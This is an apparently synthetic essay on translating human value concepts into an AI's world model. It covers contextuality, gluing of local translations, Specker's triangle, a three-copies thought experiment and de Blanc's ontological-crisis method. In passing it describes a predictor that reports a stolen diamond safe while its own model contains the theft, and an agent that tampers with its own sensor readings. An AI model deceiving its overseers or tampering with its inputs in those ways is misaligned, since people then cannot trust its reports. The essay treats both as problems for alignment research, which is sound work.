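# When local translations of a human value concept do not combine: incoherent values or an underspecified translation

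## The problem: a concept that translates everywhere in part and nowhere as a whole

People state what they value in everyday concepts. They want their friends to be well, they refuse surgery they have not consented to, and they care whether the person who wakes up in their body tomorrow will still be them. Each such *value concept* belongs to a *world model* (much of the literature calls this an ontology), which is an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. The human world model includes people, promises and illnesses. An AI system can predict the same events with a different world model that tracks far more detail and groups it in ways no human would. To act on a human concept, such a system needs a translation, a rule that picks out which states of its own model count as a person being well or having consented.

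Sometimes a good rule exists for each limited situation, but no single rule agrees with all of those rules. Either the concept is at fault or the designers set up the translation badly. The AI should behave differently in the two cases, but both produce the same symptom.

### Why an AI needs a translation

The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the inputs to human values are variables inside a person's model of the world. Someone who cares about the happiness of strangers cares about the happiness itself, including that of people they will never meet, and a false impression of it would not satisfy them. But they cannot observe happiness directly. It is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers from observations. Some of the variables people value may match nothing outside their model, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with the human's model therefore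 inherits the human's mistakes, while one that plans with a better model may lack the variables that the values refer to. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that infer what people want from what they do. Such a system can systematically misjudge a person's values if it neglects the concepts the person is using.

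An AI that skips the translation and simply predicts what people would say will repeat their mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by the research organisation ARC, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond while a human watches the vault through a camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the human will believe that the diamond is safe, and a system that predicts human answers will report it safe, even though its own model contains the theft. ARC instead wants a "direct translator" that reads the answer off the AI's own model. ARC considers only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and sets border cases aside.

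Translation starts to involve moral choices in border cases. The article *ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, imagines a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so "carbon atom" is a basic item in the machine's model. When evidence later favours nuclear physics, the machine needs a better model, which has no such basic item (Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis). Common sense would count any nucleus with six protons as carbon, but the old goal doesn't specify whether to include carbon-14, which forms the same bonds and has two extra neutrons. The article compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities also decides whether chimpanzees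 are people, perhaps without noticing.

Translation may still often succeed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites considerable evidence that concepts converge in practice: babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many representations that humans can interpret. The paper also proves when translation is guaranteed. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses if and only if hers meets two conditions. First, once its value is known, separate parts of the observations give no further information about one another. Second, its value can be worked out from any one part. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, because any chunk of the gas reveals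 it and distant chunks give no further information about one another once it is known. Many sets of observations have no such variable, so translation isn't guaranteed for them, although one may still exist.

### Contexts, overlaps and gluing

Translating a human value concept piece by piece is like mapping territory in an atlas. Each page covers one region, and if neighbouring pages show the same roads where they overlap, a reader can join them into one large map. A *context* is a limited set of situations or variables that someone can judge together, like the region on one page. A *local translation* is a rule that determines, within one context, which states of the AI's world model count as instances of the human concept. Local translations are *compatible* when they agree on whatever their contexts share. *Gluing* means combining compatible local translations into a *global translation*,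 a single rule that covers all contexts and agrees with every local translation.

Compatible pieces do not always fit together into a whole. The best-known example is the impossible triangle, or tribar, a drawing of three straight beams that seem to meet at right angles and close up into a triangle. Oscar Reutersvärd drew it in 1934, and Lionel and Roger Penrose came upon it independently in the 1950s. *The six blinds and the elephant* (2023) describes three consistent ways to view the figure, each of which leaves out one corner. With any one corner covered, the rest is a picture of an ordinary solid object. These partial views agree wherever they overlap, but no solid object matches the whole drawing. The Penroses attributed the illusion to "false connexions of the parts", each of which is acceptable by itself.

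*Contextuality* (Abramsky, 2020) turns this picture into a definition. Data are locally consistent if any two contexts agree about the features they share. They are globally consistent if a single description of all the features gives each local description when restricted to the features in that context. Abramsky calls data contextual when they are locally but not globally consistent. His main examples come from quantum physics, where an experimenter can measure certain quantities together and others only separately, but he also finds the pattern in logic. Two theories that do not contradict each other in their shared vocabulary can always be joined consistently, but three theories may not be, even if every two of them agree.

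Gears give a simpler example of the same problem. Meshing gears must turn in opposite directions, so a ring of four turns freely while a ring of three or five locks, even though every neighbouring pair fits. *Impossible by Degrees* (Ghrist and Ghrist, 2026) uses such rings to separate ambiguity from impossibility. The ring of four is ambiguous because it can turn in two ways and nothing in the mesh favours either, while the ring of three is impossible because it cannot turn at all. Similarly, an ambiguous value concept leaves the AI with several complete translations, and somebody has to choose one, whereas an impossible concept leaves it with none.

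### The three-copies case

Suppose that a machine copies a person into three later people, a, b and c, each of whom remembers the earlier person's life and claims it as their own. When people consider any two of them, whether a and b, b and c, or a and c, they judge that exactly one is the original and protect that one's interests, such as the savings account and the instructions to doctors. They may choose either of the two, but never both or neither.

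The contexts here are the three pairs, and any two pairs have one person in common. Under the rule for a and b, a may or may not be the original, and the same is true under the rule for a and c, so the local translations are compatible. They do not glue, because assigning the labels "original" and "copy" to three people always gives some pair the same label, which the rule for that pair forbids. The concept would merely be ambiguous with two copies, but a third makes it impossible to satisfy. If people settle the three pairs one at a time, someone will be the original in one pair and a copy in another.

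In 1960 the mathematician Ernst Specker told much the same story about boxes. A seer who does not want his daughter to marry asks each suitor to predict which of three closed boxes contain gems. Every prediction calls at least two boxes full or at least two empty, and the seer has the suitor open two that he called the same. One always turns out full and the other empty, so every suitor fails, although by ordinary reasoning a random guess should succeed one time in four. Eventually the daughter, who likes one of the suitors, opens a box he called full and one he called empty. He is right about both, and the third box will not open. Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010) argue in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* that anyone who thinks opening a box reveals what was already there must conclude that the contents of the first box the suitor opens depend on which other box he opens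 with it.

The boxes never produce an outright contradiction, because nobody can open all three. Abramsky makes the same observation about quantum experiments. The copies are a problem for AI because, unlike the boxes, all three can be encountered together. The AI's world model contains a, b and c at once, and all three can turn up at the bank on the same morning, but people have no verdict for the three together.

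The three-copies case was invented for this text, and its judgment rule is stipulated rather than drawn from findings about people. The case rests on an old puzzle. If being the same person consists in continuity of memory and character, then two future people can both be continuous with one present person, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Personal Identity* discusses whether one can really become two. People's actual judgments only partly fit the stipulated rule. In the studies reported in *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018), people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at the same time, which breaks the rule. The results in *Is personal identity intransitive?* come closer. Most participants identified with a single individual whenever they had any reason to prefer one, and which individual they chose depended on the other candidates.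 The three-copies case is also much tidier than the mismatches that worry ARC most, in which an AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not look like concepts at all.

### Two diagnoses and four responses

One diagnosis is that the human concept is incoherent. On this view, people hold three judgments about a, b and c that cannot all be right, and they never noticed because nobody had met three copies before. The AI's more detailed model merely exposed the conflict. A cleverer translator would do no better, because the concept has no consistent content to find.

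The other possible diagnosis is that the translation is at fault, because the designers may have specified it in the wrong form or too loosely. The designers asked for a label, "original" or "copy", that applies to each person separately. Perhaps people were instead comparing two people and judging which had the better claim. Such comparisons can fit together, as when a has a better claim than b, b than c, and a than c. If so, the contradiction came from treating a comparison as a label. The specification is too loose if the designers accept any rule that matches human verdicts on the examples at hand. The AI may then end up with three local rules that fit those examples but miss the concept behind them, and the rules' failure to glue would be little evidence of what people value.

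Designers can respond in four main ways. They can treat the concept as incoherent and drop, split or repair it. They can keep separate values for separate contexts, so that "the original" means one thing when a appears with b, another when a appears with c, and nothing outside such contexts. They can coarsen the AI's world model by merging states until the distinction that causes the problem disappears. Or they can have the AI defer to human reflection and wait for people to work out what they want the concept to mean.

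Anthropic already relies on context and reflection in its guidance for its Claude models. It writes that an ethical term it leaves undefined should generally mean whatever it normally means "when used in that context", and that Claude need not settle the definition before acting. If there is neither a universal ethics nor a consensus that human traditions would grow toward, Anthropic wants Claude to follow the ideals in the guidance, as refined by reflection that people committed to those ideals would endorse. The advice about context works for each pair of copies but fails when all three appear, because the word has no normal use there.

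The AI's response determines whom it protects. Suppose an AI looks after the earlier person's savings, and a, b and c each ask for them. If the AI treats the concept as incoherent, it may stop protecting anyone as the original, or it may adopt a replacement such as "continues the earlier person's life" and protect all three. If it uses separate values for each context, it might pay a when a and b ask together, then pay b when b returns with c, so b's claim would depend on who else is asking. A coarsened model might represent only "the person's continuation", in which case the AI would protect the group but could not recognize that one member was robbing another. An AI that defers would probably freeze the account until people decided, which would protect all three from a wrong decision but leave whichever of them needs the money this week without it.

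## How compatible local translations fail to combine

Local translations that agree on their overlaps always combine if each one is a single function that gives a definite answer for every variable in its context. When any two of these functions give the same answer for every variable they share, a designer can put all the answers in one list. No variable gets two different answers, so the list is itself a function and can serve as the global translation. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, call this fact "quite trivial", and it holds for any number of contexts, however they overlap. Compatible translations can therefore fail to combine only if at least one of them is not a function of this kind.

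### Four sources of failure

In the three-copies case, the rule for each pair isn't a single function, because it allows two answers about which person is the original. Kishida (2016), in *Logic of Local Inference for Contextuality in Quantum Physics and Beyond*, describes the general set-up, in which every context has a set of admissible combinations of values, much as a database table lists the combinations of entries that occur. Such contexts are compatible if they admit the same values for whatever they share, as the pair rules do. Combining the rules still requires picking one answer per pair so that the picks agree about each person. There are eight ways to pick an original from each of the three pairs. In six of them, one person is the original in one pair and a copy in another. In the other two, where the picks run in a circle, this happens to all three people. So no set of picks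 gives a list of three functions that agree where they overlap.

Gluing can also fail when the local data are probabilities. People disagree, so a designer may know only that 90% of answers about a and b name exactly one original. Two contexts that include a are compatible if a has the same overall chance of being called the original in both. The designer needs one probability distribution over complete labellings of a, b and c that reproduces the frequencies for every pair, and there may not be one.

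Sometimes the local translations leave the choice of labels open. Suppose that in each of three contexts an AI's model contains a scale that separates states that are better for a person from states that are worse, but nothing in the model indicates which end is which. Designers can compare two scales through events that occur in both contexts, and flip one if they run in opposite directions. This can make any two scales match. But if these comparisons show that the first runs the same way as the second, the second the same way as the third, and the third opposite to the first, no choice of directions works for all three. A Möbius strip has the same structure. Anyone can label the two edges of a short stretch "upper" and "lower", but following the edges once around the strip swaps the labels. *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (Carù, 2017) describes obstructions to gluing in terms of torsors,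 which are collections of equally good options with no preferred starting point, such as the two directions of a scale.

In the remaining kind of failure, the functions glue but the result still isn't good enough. Designers usually want the human's model and the AI's model to match when somebody intervenes, which is roughly what causal abstraction requires. Suppose a patient can take two medicines, and each of two contexts contains the patient's pain and a different one of the medicines. In each context, the translation of "pain" correctly predicts what happens when a doctor gives that medicine. Both contexts use the same function for pain, so the translations glue. But if people think each medicine helps regardless of the other, while in the AI's model the two cancel out, the human model will wrongly predict what happens when a doctor prescribes both. Local checks would miss this error because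 neither context contains that intervention.

Checking more states wouldn't necessarily help either. Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, proves that observing a variable and setting it can have different consequences. In the paper's example, a hidden common cause, active with probability p, switches on both X and Y. Someone who sees that X is on can be certain that Y is on too, but switching X on reveals nothing about the hidden cause, so the chance that Y is on remains p. A translation can therefore match the AI's model on every state that people observe and still mislead anyone who acts on it.

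### Sections and a test by linear equations

Abramsky and Brandenburger developed their framework for quantum experiments, but the definitions don't depend on physics. The definitions start with a finite set of variables, a set of possible outcomes for each variable, and a list of contexts. A *section* over some variables assigns an outcome to each of them. Restricting a section to fewer variables means dropping the outcomes of the others. Sections are compatible, as before, if they agree on the variables they share, and a *global section* assigns an outcome to every variable.

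The same vocabulary works for probabilities. Each context has a probability distribution over its sections, and restricting it to fewer variables means adding up the probabilities of all the sections that agree on those variables. A global section is a distribution over complete assignments that restricts to every context's distribution.

In the three-copies case, the variables are a, b and c, the outcomes are "original" and "copy", and the contexts are the three pairs. Abramsky and Brandenburger write about measurements, not values, so this application is an inference. But the mathematics requires only a list of contexts, so it applies to values too.

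To find out whether a global section exists, a designer can give each complete assignment an unknown weight. For every context and every possible answer in it, the weights of the complete assignments that contain this answer must add up to its probability. The global sections are exactly the nonnegative solutions to these equations. *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (Sheng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a review of the field, gives the same test. For the three copies, the test has eight unknown weights and twelve equations, one for each of the four possible answers in each of the three pairs.

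Suppose the pair rules hold without exception. Each person must be the original half the time. If a were the original in 70% of cases, b would be the original in 30%, c in 70%, and a in 30%, which is a contradiction. Six of the twelve equations now have zero on the right-hand side, because people never call both members of a pair originals or both copies. The weight of every complete assignment appears in at least one of those six equations, since some pair always shares a label. Weights can't be negative, so those that add up to zero must all be zero. All eight weights are therefore zero, which is impossible because they must add up to one.

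The failure depends on the ban on negative weights. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that every compatible family of distributions has a solution if weights may be negative. For the three copies, one solution gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the six assignments that use both labels, and −1/4 to each of the two that use only one. These weights add up to one and reproduce the rule for every pair. For instance, a and b are both originals in one assignment with weight 1/4 and in another with weight −1/4, so the total is zero. But each weight represents a share of a population, which can't be negative, so a designer who solves the equations without this constraint will find a global translation that no population could hold.

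### The three copies as Specker's triangle

The three-copies case has the same structure as Specker's parable of the three boxes, a pattern physicists call Specker's triangle. The case is small enough to check by hand, and the table groups its eight complete labellings by which copy, if any, differs from the others.

| Labelling | Number of labellings | Pairs with exactly one original | Pair rules met |
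|---|---|---|---|
| All three have the same label | 2 | none | 0 |
| a differs from b and c | 2 | a and b, a and c | 2 |
| b differs from a and c | 2 | a and b, b and c | 2 |
| c differs from a and b | 2 | a and c, b and c | 2 |

Six labellings meet two of the three rules, two meet none, and no labelling meets all three. If "original" counts as 1 and "copy" as 0, each rule requires two labels to add up to 1, so meeting all three rules would give a total of 3. But each person belongs to two pairs, so the total counts every label twice and must be even. Kishida uses the same argument for an example with four variables, and it works for any ring with an odd number of people in which neighbours must have different labels.

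A designer can't discover this fault by inspecting contexts one at a time, because the pair rules don't contradict each other within any single context. Kishida distinguishes this global inconsistency from local inconsistency, in which the statements about a single context contradict each other. For example, if someone holds that exactly one of a and b is the original, and also that either both are or neither is, no answer for that pair is admissible.

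Failures also vary in strength. Abramsky and Brandenburger call the data strongly contextual when no complete assignment fits them, as with the three copies. A milder kind comes from the physicist Lucien Hardy. Suppose there are four yes-or-no questions, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and people can answer an A question together with a B question but never two with the same letter. They never answer "no" to both A1 and B2, "no" to both A2 and B1, or "yes" to both A2 and B2. Every other pair of answers is acceptable, including "no" to both A1 and B1. But if A1 is "no", B2 must be "yes", and if B1 is "no", A2 must be "yes", which makes A2 and B2 both "yes". So no complete assignment that fits the data includes "no" to both A1 and B1, although some complete assignments do fit, such as "yes" to A1 and B1 and "no" to A2 and B2.

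An AI could adopt a global translation of a concept like Hardy's without breaking any of the rules, but it would have to reject at least one verdict that people accept. In the mildest cases, every acceptable answer belongs to some complete assignment, but no mix of complete assignments reproduces the frequencies of the answers. This is true of the data in Abramsky and Brandenburger's version of Bell's theorem, which shows that quantum physics violates a limit on classical correlations.

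Whether the verdicts about the copies glue also depends on the form of the translation. Sheng and colleagues read the Penrose triangle as three judgments about which of two beams appears closer. B appears closer than A, C closer than B, and A closer than C, so no overall order fits all three. If people who pick an original are comparing claims, six of the eight possible sets of picks fit an overall order, and only the two circular ones don't. If the same picks are labels, none of the eight sets fits. Picks that never run in a circle would therefore suggest that people are comparing.

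### Which arrangements of contexts always glue

Compatible local translations can fail to combine only when there are at least three contexts. Sargsyan explains that with two, any admissible answer in the first context gives an answer on the overlap, and compatibility guarantees that the second context admits a matching answer. For example, if people judge only a against b and b against c, they can call a and c originals and b a copy. This breaks no rule because nobody has compared a with c.

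The same holds for probabilities. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, show that two compatible distributions always have a joint distribution, and they identify the one with the highest entropy, which adds no correlations beyond those in the data. For these two pairs, sampling from it means choosing b's label first, then choosing the labels of a and c independently, according to how often each occurs with b's label.

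With three or more contexts, gluing depends on how they overlap. *Vorob'ev's theorem* (1962) states that every compatible family of distributions on an arrangement of contexts has a global section if and only if the arrangement is acyclic. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) gives a simple test for this, which is to repeatedly discard any context that lies wholly inside another and then delete a variable that belongs to only one of the remaining contexts. If this eventually removes every variable, the arrangement is acyclic.

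In a chain made of the pairs a–b and b–c, a belongs to only one pair, so the procedure can remove it first and then remove the others. In the triangle, each copy belongs to two pairs, so the procedure can't start. If people had a verdict about all three copies, the three pairs would lie inside one larger context and the procedure would finish at once. But no such verdict could be compatible with all the pair rules, so people would have to give up at least one rule to reach it.

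The proof for acyclic arrangements shows why compatible local translations always combine in them. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) orders the contexts so that each new one's overlap with all the earlier ones lies within a single earlier context. Adding a context is then the same as gluing two, and a designer can repeat this step until every context is included. In a triangle, the last pair overlaps the earlier ones in two people who never appeared together in an earlier context, so their labels may not fit.

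The same condition applies whether the designer has frequencies or only lists of acceptable verdicts. Database researchers proved it for tables in 1983, apparently without knowing Vorob'ev's work, and Atserias and Kolaitis prove a single theorem that covers both cases. An acyclic arrangement guarantees that compatible local data combine, but data on a cyclic arrangement can sometimes combine too. Suppose four copies form a ring, and people judge each one only against its two neighbours. If neighbours must have different labels, the labels can alternate between "original" and "copy". If people instead required one of the four pairs to share a label, no labelling would satisfy all four rules, even though the contexts would be the same.

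Asking people to judge larger groups doesn't remove the risk unless they can judge all the copies together. Suppose there are four copies and people can judge any three but not all four. Each copy now belongs to three contexts, so the deletion procedure gets stuck again. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) notes that arrangements of this type, which include every group except the full one, were pivotal in the proof of Vorob'ev's theorem. The counting method that Atserias and Kolaitis use gives a concrete example of the failure. Suppose each copy has a grade of 0, 1 or 2. The grades in three of the trios must add up to a multiple of 3, and those in the fourth must leave a remainder of 1 when their total is divided by 3. Each rule is easy to satisfy, and the rules are compatible. But adding the four totals counts every copy three times, so the sum must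 be a multiple of 3, while the rules require a remainder of 1.

Value judgments can fail to combine in a loop of three, whereas quantum measurements need a loop of at least four. People who can compare any two copies may still have no idea what to say about three. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves a version of the theorem for measurements where any group whose members are compatible in pairs can be measured together. A triangle can't cause a failure there, because its three members form a single context. The smallest loop that can cause one has four members. Abramsky likewise notes that quantum physics can't produce Specker's triangle.

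### When the pair rule holds only most of the time

Real verdicts will probably break the pair rule sometimes. Suppose that for each pair, people name exactly one original with probability p and otherwise give both the same label, and that each person is labeled the original half the time. A joint distribution then exists only if p is at most 2/3. Abramsky derives this limit from the general inequality that if N statements can't all be true together, their probabilities add up to at most N − 1. The three statements here, one for each pair, each have probability p, so 3p can't exceed 2.

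A joint distribution here describes a population in which everyone has a fixed, complete labelling of a, b and c and reports the relevant part when asked about a pair. Nobody's labelling can meet more than two of the three rules, so the population's average can't exceed two-thirds. A population divided equally among the six labellings that meet two rules reaches this limit. For lower values of p, some people would label a, b and c alike. If answers named exactly one original 90% of the time, however, disagreement between people with fixed labellings could not explain them. At least some people's labels would have to depend on which pair they were considering.

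The *contextual fraction* measures how far the data are from any such population. In *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017) split the data into a part that has a joint distribution and a part that can be any compatible data. They make the first part as large as possible, and the contextual fraction is the remaining share. It is 0 when a joint distribution exists and 1 when the data are strongly contextual. Computers can routinely find it by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

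For the three copies, let λ be the share of the data with a joint distribution. On average, that share meets at most two of the three rules, and the rest meets at most three. The data meet 3p rules on average, so 3p is at most 2λ + 3(1 − λ), which means that λ is at most 3 − 3p. The contextual fraction is therefore at least 3p − 2. A mixture with weight 3 − 3p on the population that meets exactly two rules and weight 3p − 2 on data that follow all three rules perfectly achieves this value. At p = 0.9, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the contextual fraction is 0.7.

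The table shows how the fraction grows. Its middle columns give the solution to the linear equations that treats all three people and both labels alike.

| Chance p that a pair has exactly one original | Weight of each of the 6 labellings that meet two rules | Weight of each of the 2 labellings that meet none | Contextual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
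| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | −0.175 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

This agrees with a theorem by Abramsky and colleagues that the contextual fraction equals the largest violation of any inequality that all joint distributions satisfy, as a share of the largest violation possible. Here the data exceed the limit of 2 by 3p − 2, and the largest possible excess is 1. *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) finds that data on a single loop of pairs never violate more than one of the basic inequalities, so the fraction rises in proportion to that violation.

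The same reasoning applies to larger rings. In a ring of five copies where neighbours should differ, a labelling can satisfy at most four of the five rules, so the limit on p rises to 0.8. If p is 0.9, the contextual fraction is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the triangle. In a ring of four or six, p has no such limit, because alternating labels satisfy every rule.

A fraction of 0.7 means that a mixture of complete labellings can account for at most 30% of the data, not that 70% of people are confused. We can't tell from the fraction whether the human concept or the translation is at fault, because designers who mistook a comparison for a label could get the same figures. The fraction also presupposes compatible data. If people call *a* the original more often beside *b* than beside *c*, the data are incompatible, and tests on human judgments have to deal with that first.

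Abramsky and colleagues also prove that merging outcomes never raises the fraction, and that combining two independent cases gives a higher fraction than either case has alone, unless one of those fractions is zero or one. For example, two independent trios with fractions of 0.7 each have a joint fraction of 0.91, because only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the combined data still fits a joint distribution.

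### The loop test and what it misses

Checking every labelling is easy for three people, but thirty people have more than a billion possible labellings. If the rules only require pairs of labels to match or differ, a faster check is to give any person a label and follow a loop of pairs, switching the label whenever a pair must differ and keeping it otherwise. If the first person ends up with the opposite label, no labelling can satisfy all the rules on that loop. This happens on the triangle, where the label switches three times, but not on a ring of four, where it switches four times and returns to the original.

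Mathematicians call the total change around a loop its *holonomy*. For the copies, each pair that must differ counts as 1, each pair that must match counts as 0, and the holonomy is whether the sum around the loop is odd or even. If a labelling exists, each number is the difference between two neighbouring labels. These differences cancel around a closed loop, leaving an even sum, so an odd sum proves that there is no labelling. The same sum works for the three better-or-worse scales, with 1 for each pair that runs in opposite directions.

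Logical paradoxes fail the same test. Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, discuss lists of sentences in which each one says that the next is true, except for the last, which says that the first is false. The whole list contradicts itself because it contains a single reversal. Dropping any one sentence makes the rest consistent, so the fault doesn't belong to any particular sentence. In the three-copies case too, removing any one of the pair rules would restore consistency, so a designer can't use the test to decide which rule to give up.

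Sargsyan gives a machine-checked proof of the loop test as part of a formal account of causal models. The proof is written in Cubical Agda, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows, and it adds no unproved assumptions. It shows that each pair in Specker's triangle has admissible answers, that the pairs are compatible, and that all eight complete assignments fail. It also shows in general that a nonzero total around a loop rules out a global labelling. For the triangle, the converse also holds, so a labelling exists whenever the total is zero. By contrast, a ring of four has a total of zero and an explicit labelling that works.

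Sargsyan warns that a program that builds a large causal model by joining smaller ones needs a separate check of the whole. The warning can reasonably be applied to AI translation, because a designer who tests local translations two contexts at a time would approve all three pair rules. But Sargsyan built the example by hand and says it shows that the failure can happen, not that it is common. The example confirms that open choices can block gluing in a causal setting, but it contains no interventions, so it doesn't address cases like the two medicines, in which the functions glue and the interventions go wrong.

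The simple loop test works only when each rule fixes exactly how two labels differ. Many rules are looser, like Hardy's "not both no", which allows three pairs of answers. For these, researchers use cohomology, a branch of mathematics that measures what prevents local pieces from forming a whole. It replaces each set of admissible answers with formal sums, in which answers can be added or subtracted. This turns the problem into algebra, and a nonzero result proves that a local answer can't be part of any complete assignment. But allowing subtraction also makes the test miss some real failures.

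In Hardy's example, the answer "no" to both A1 and B1 can't extend to all four questions, because that would require answering "no" to both A1 and B2, which the rule forbids. In the algebra, however, we can take the answer "yes, no" for A1 and B2, subtract "yes, yes" and add "no, yes". For each question alone, the two "yes" terms cancel and leave "no". The sum therefore behaves like the forbidden "no, no", even though every term in it is admissible. With this sum, everything fits together and the obstruction is zero.

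Cohomology can miss strong failures, in which no complete assignment exists, as well as mild ones like Hardy's. It detects most of the well-known strong failures. The only exception known before Carù's work involved five unevenly overlapping contexts, and researchers had conjectured that the test would detect every strong failure if the contexts were symmetric and well connected. Carù disproved this with an example in which two observers each choose between two four-outcome measurements. No complete assignment fits the data, yet the obstruction is zero for every local answer. A nonzero obstruction therefore shows that gluing is impossible, but after a zero one a designer still has to search the complete assignments or, if the data are probabilities, solve the linear equations.

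## What ontological-crisis proposals do when no single map exists

An agent such as the diamond-making machine faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces the world model in which its designers wrote its goal. A goal that concerned only the agent's own sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same whichever model it uses. But designers usually care about the environment, and an agent that pursues good readings may tamper with whatever produces them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, therefore proposes that the agent translate its goal into the new model. Translation proposals differ in whether they assume that one translation covers everything, and in what they would produce if none did.

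### Fitting one map

De Blanc's method works on finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends only on the new state. A table of transition probabilities for each action and a table of sensor probabilities describe the whole model. The old and new models must have the same actions and sensors.

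The old utility function, U, assigns a value to every state of the old model. To reuse it, the agent needs a map φ that runs from the new model back to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability for every old state. The value of a new state s is then the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over all old states t.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on the labels of their states. If the models are almost identical, φ should match their states almost one to one. To find such a map, the method also fits a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, look up what the old model predicts, and translate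 the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold when the agent starts in the old model and translates through the new one, and matching states should lead to the same sensor readings.

The method measures errors by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The method adds up the divergences for all states and actions in both directions and for the sensors, then looks for the two maps with the lowest total.

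De Blanc tried this on a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best solution that de Blanc's program found, φ matches the ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle cell has no counterpart, so φ splits it between the old second cell, with probability 0.503, and the old third, with probability 0.496.

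The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, which agrees with common sense. But this goal avoids the difficulty, because both of the old cells that φ blends had a value of 0. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the middle cell would have a value of 0.496, although nobody decided whether it should count. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes descriptions of such crises for typically using examples whose resolution seems moderately obvious, and the corridor is one of them.

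The method assumes that a single map exists. φ gives each new state one set of probabilities, which stays the same whatever the agent is comparing that state with, so a translation can't vary by context. The method also can't detect that no translation exists, because it just returns the best maps it can find. A designer might treat a large leftover error as a warning, but some error remains even in the corridor example. An agent that steps right from the second of the five cells always reaches the third, but if it predicts this step through the old model using de Blanc's maps, it gives the third cell a probability of only 28% and the fourth about 72%. De Blanc doesn't say how much error is too much.

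The search also doesn't show whether several translations are possible. De Blanc's program starts from random maps and makes small changes as long as they help. Over ten runs it stopped at several *local optima*, which are maps that no small change improves, and de Blanc reports the best. It may have stopped at different maps because it got stuck, or because quite different translations work about equally well. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it mainly to get others working on the problem.

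### One half for every copy

De Blanc's central idea, a blended map, can be applied to the three-copies case, although De Blanc doesn't discuss copies of people and the case lacks the actions and sensor readings that the exact algorithm needs. The AI would give each of a, b and c a probability of being the original, and the pair rules set each of these probabilities at one half.

So a blended translation exists even though no complete labelling does. It passes a check on averages, because the expected number of originals in each pair is exactly one. An AI that only adds up expected values would therefore not detect that a complete labelling is impossible.

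Problems arise when the AI has to assign actual labels. If it draws each person's label independently, a pair has exactly one original half the time, two originals a quarter of the time, and none a quarter of the time. The best mixture of complete labellings gives each pair exactly one original two-thirds of the time. The blend also implies one and a half originals in total. If the AI paid each of the three people half of the earlier person's savings, it would need 150% of the money in the account. It could pay each a third instead, but no judgment about a pair supports that figure.

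Two copies give the same blend, although their labels can easily satisfy the rule. The table compares the two cases, assuming people choose each member of a pair equally often. Divergence from the pair rule is in bits (base-2 logarithm).

| | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given person is the original | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often independent draws meet a pair rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
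| How often the best mixture of complete labellings meets it | 1 | 2/3 |
| Divergence per pair, independent draws | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Divergence per pair, best mixture | 0 | 0.58 bits |

With independent draws, the ambiguous case (two copies) and the impossible case (three copies) look the same on every measure. The best mixture distinguishes them because it records which labels occur together. For two copies, it can consist of "a is the original" and "b is the original", which both satisfy the rule, while for three, every labelling in the mixture breaks at least one rule. A designer who wants to detect an obstruction should therefore store probabilities for complete labellings rather than for each person separately.

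A probability of one half can have at least three causes, and each needs a different response. In the corridor, the cause is symmetry. Reversing the corridor and swapping left and right leaves the middle cell in place and exchanges the two old cells, so nothing in the models favours either. (The small gap between 0.503 and 0.496 presumably comes from the search.) More facts wouldn't help, but the AI could pick one cell and keep to its choice. Another cause is ignorance. Suppose there are two copies, and people count whoever has the earlier person's body as the original. If the AI hasn't read the log that records who that is, it should do so. With three copies and the pair rules, the cause is an obstruction, and neither more facts nor a consistent choice can help.

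### Keeping the old model

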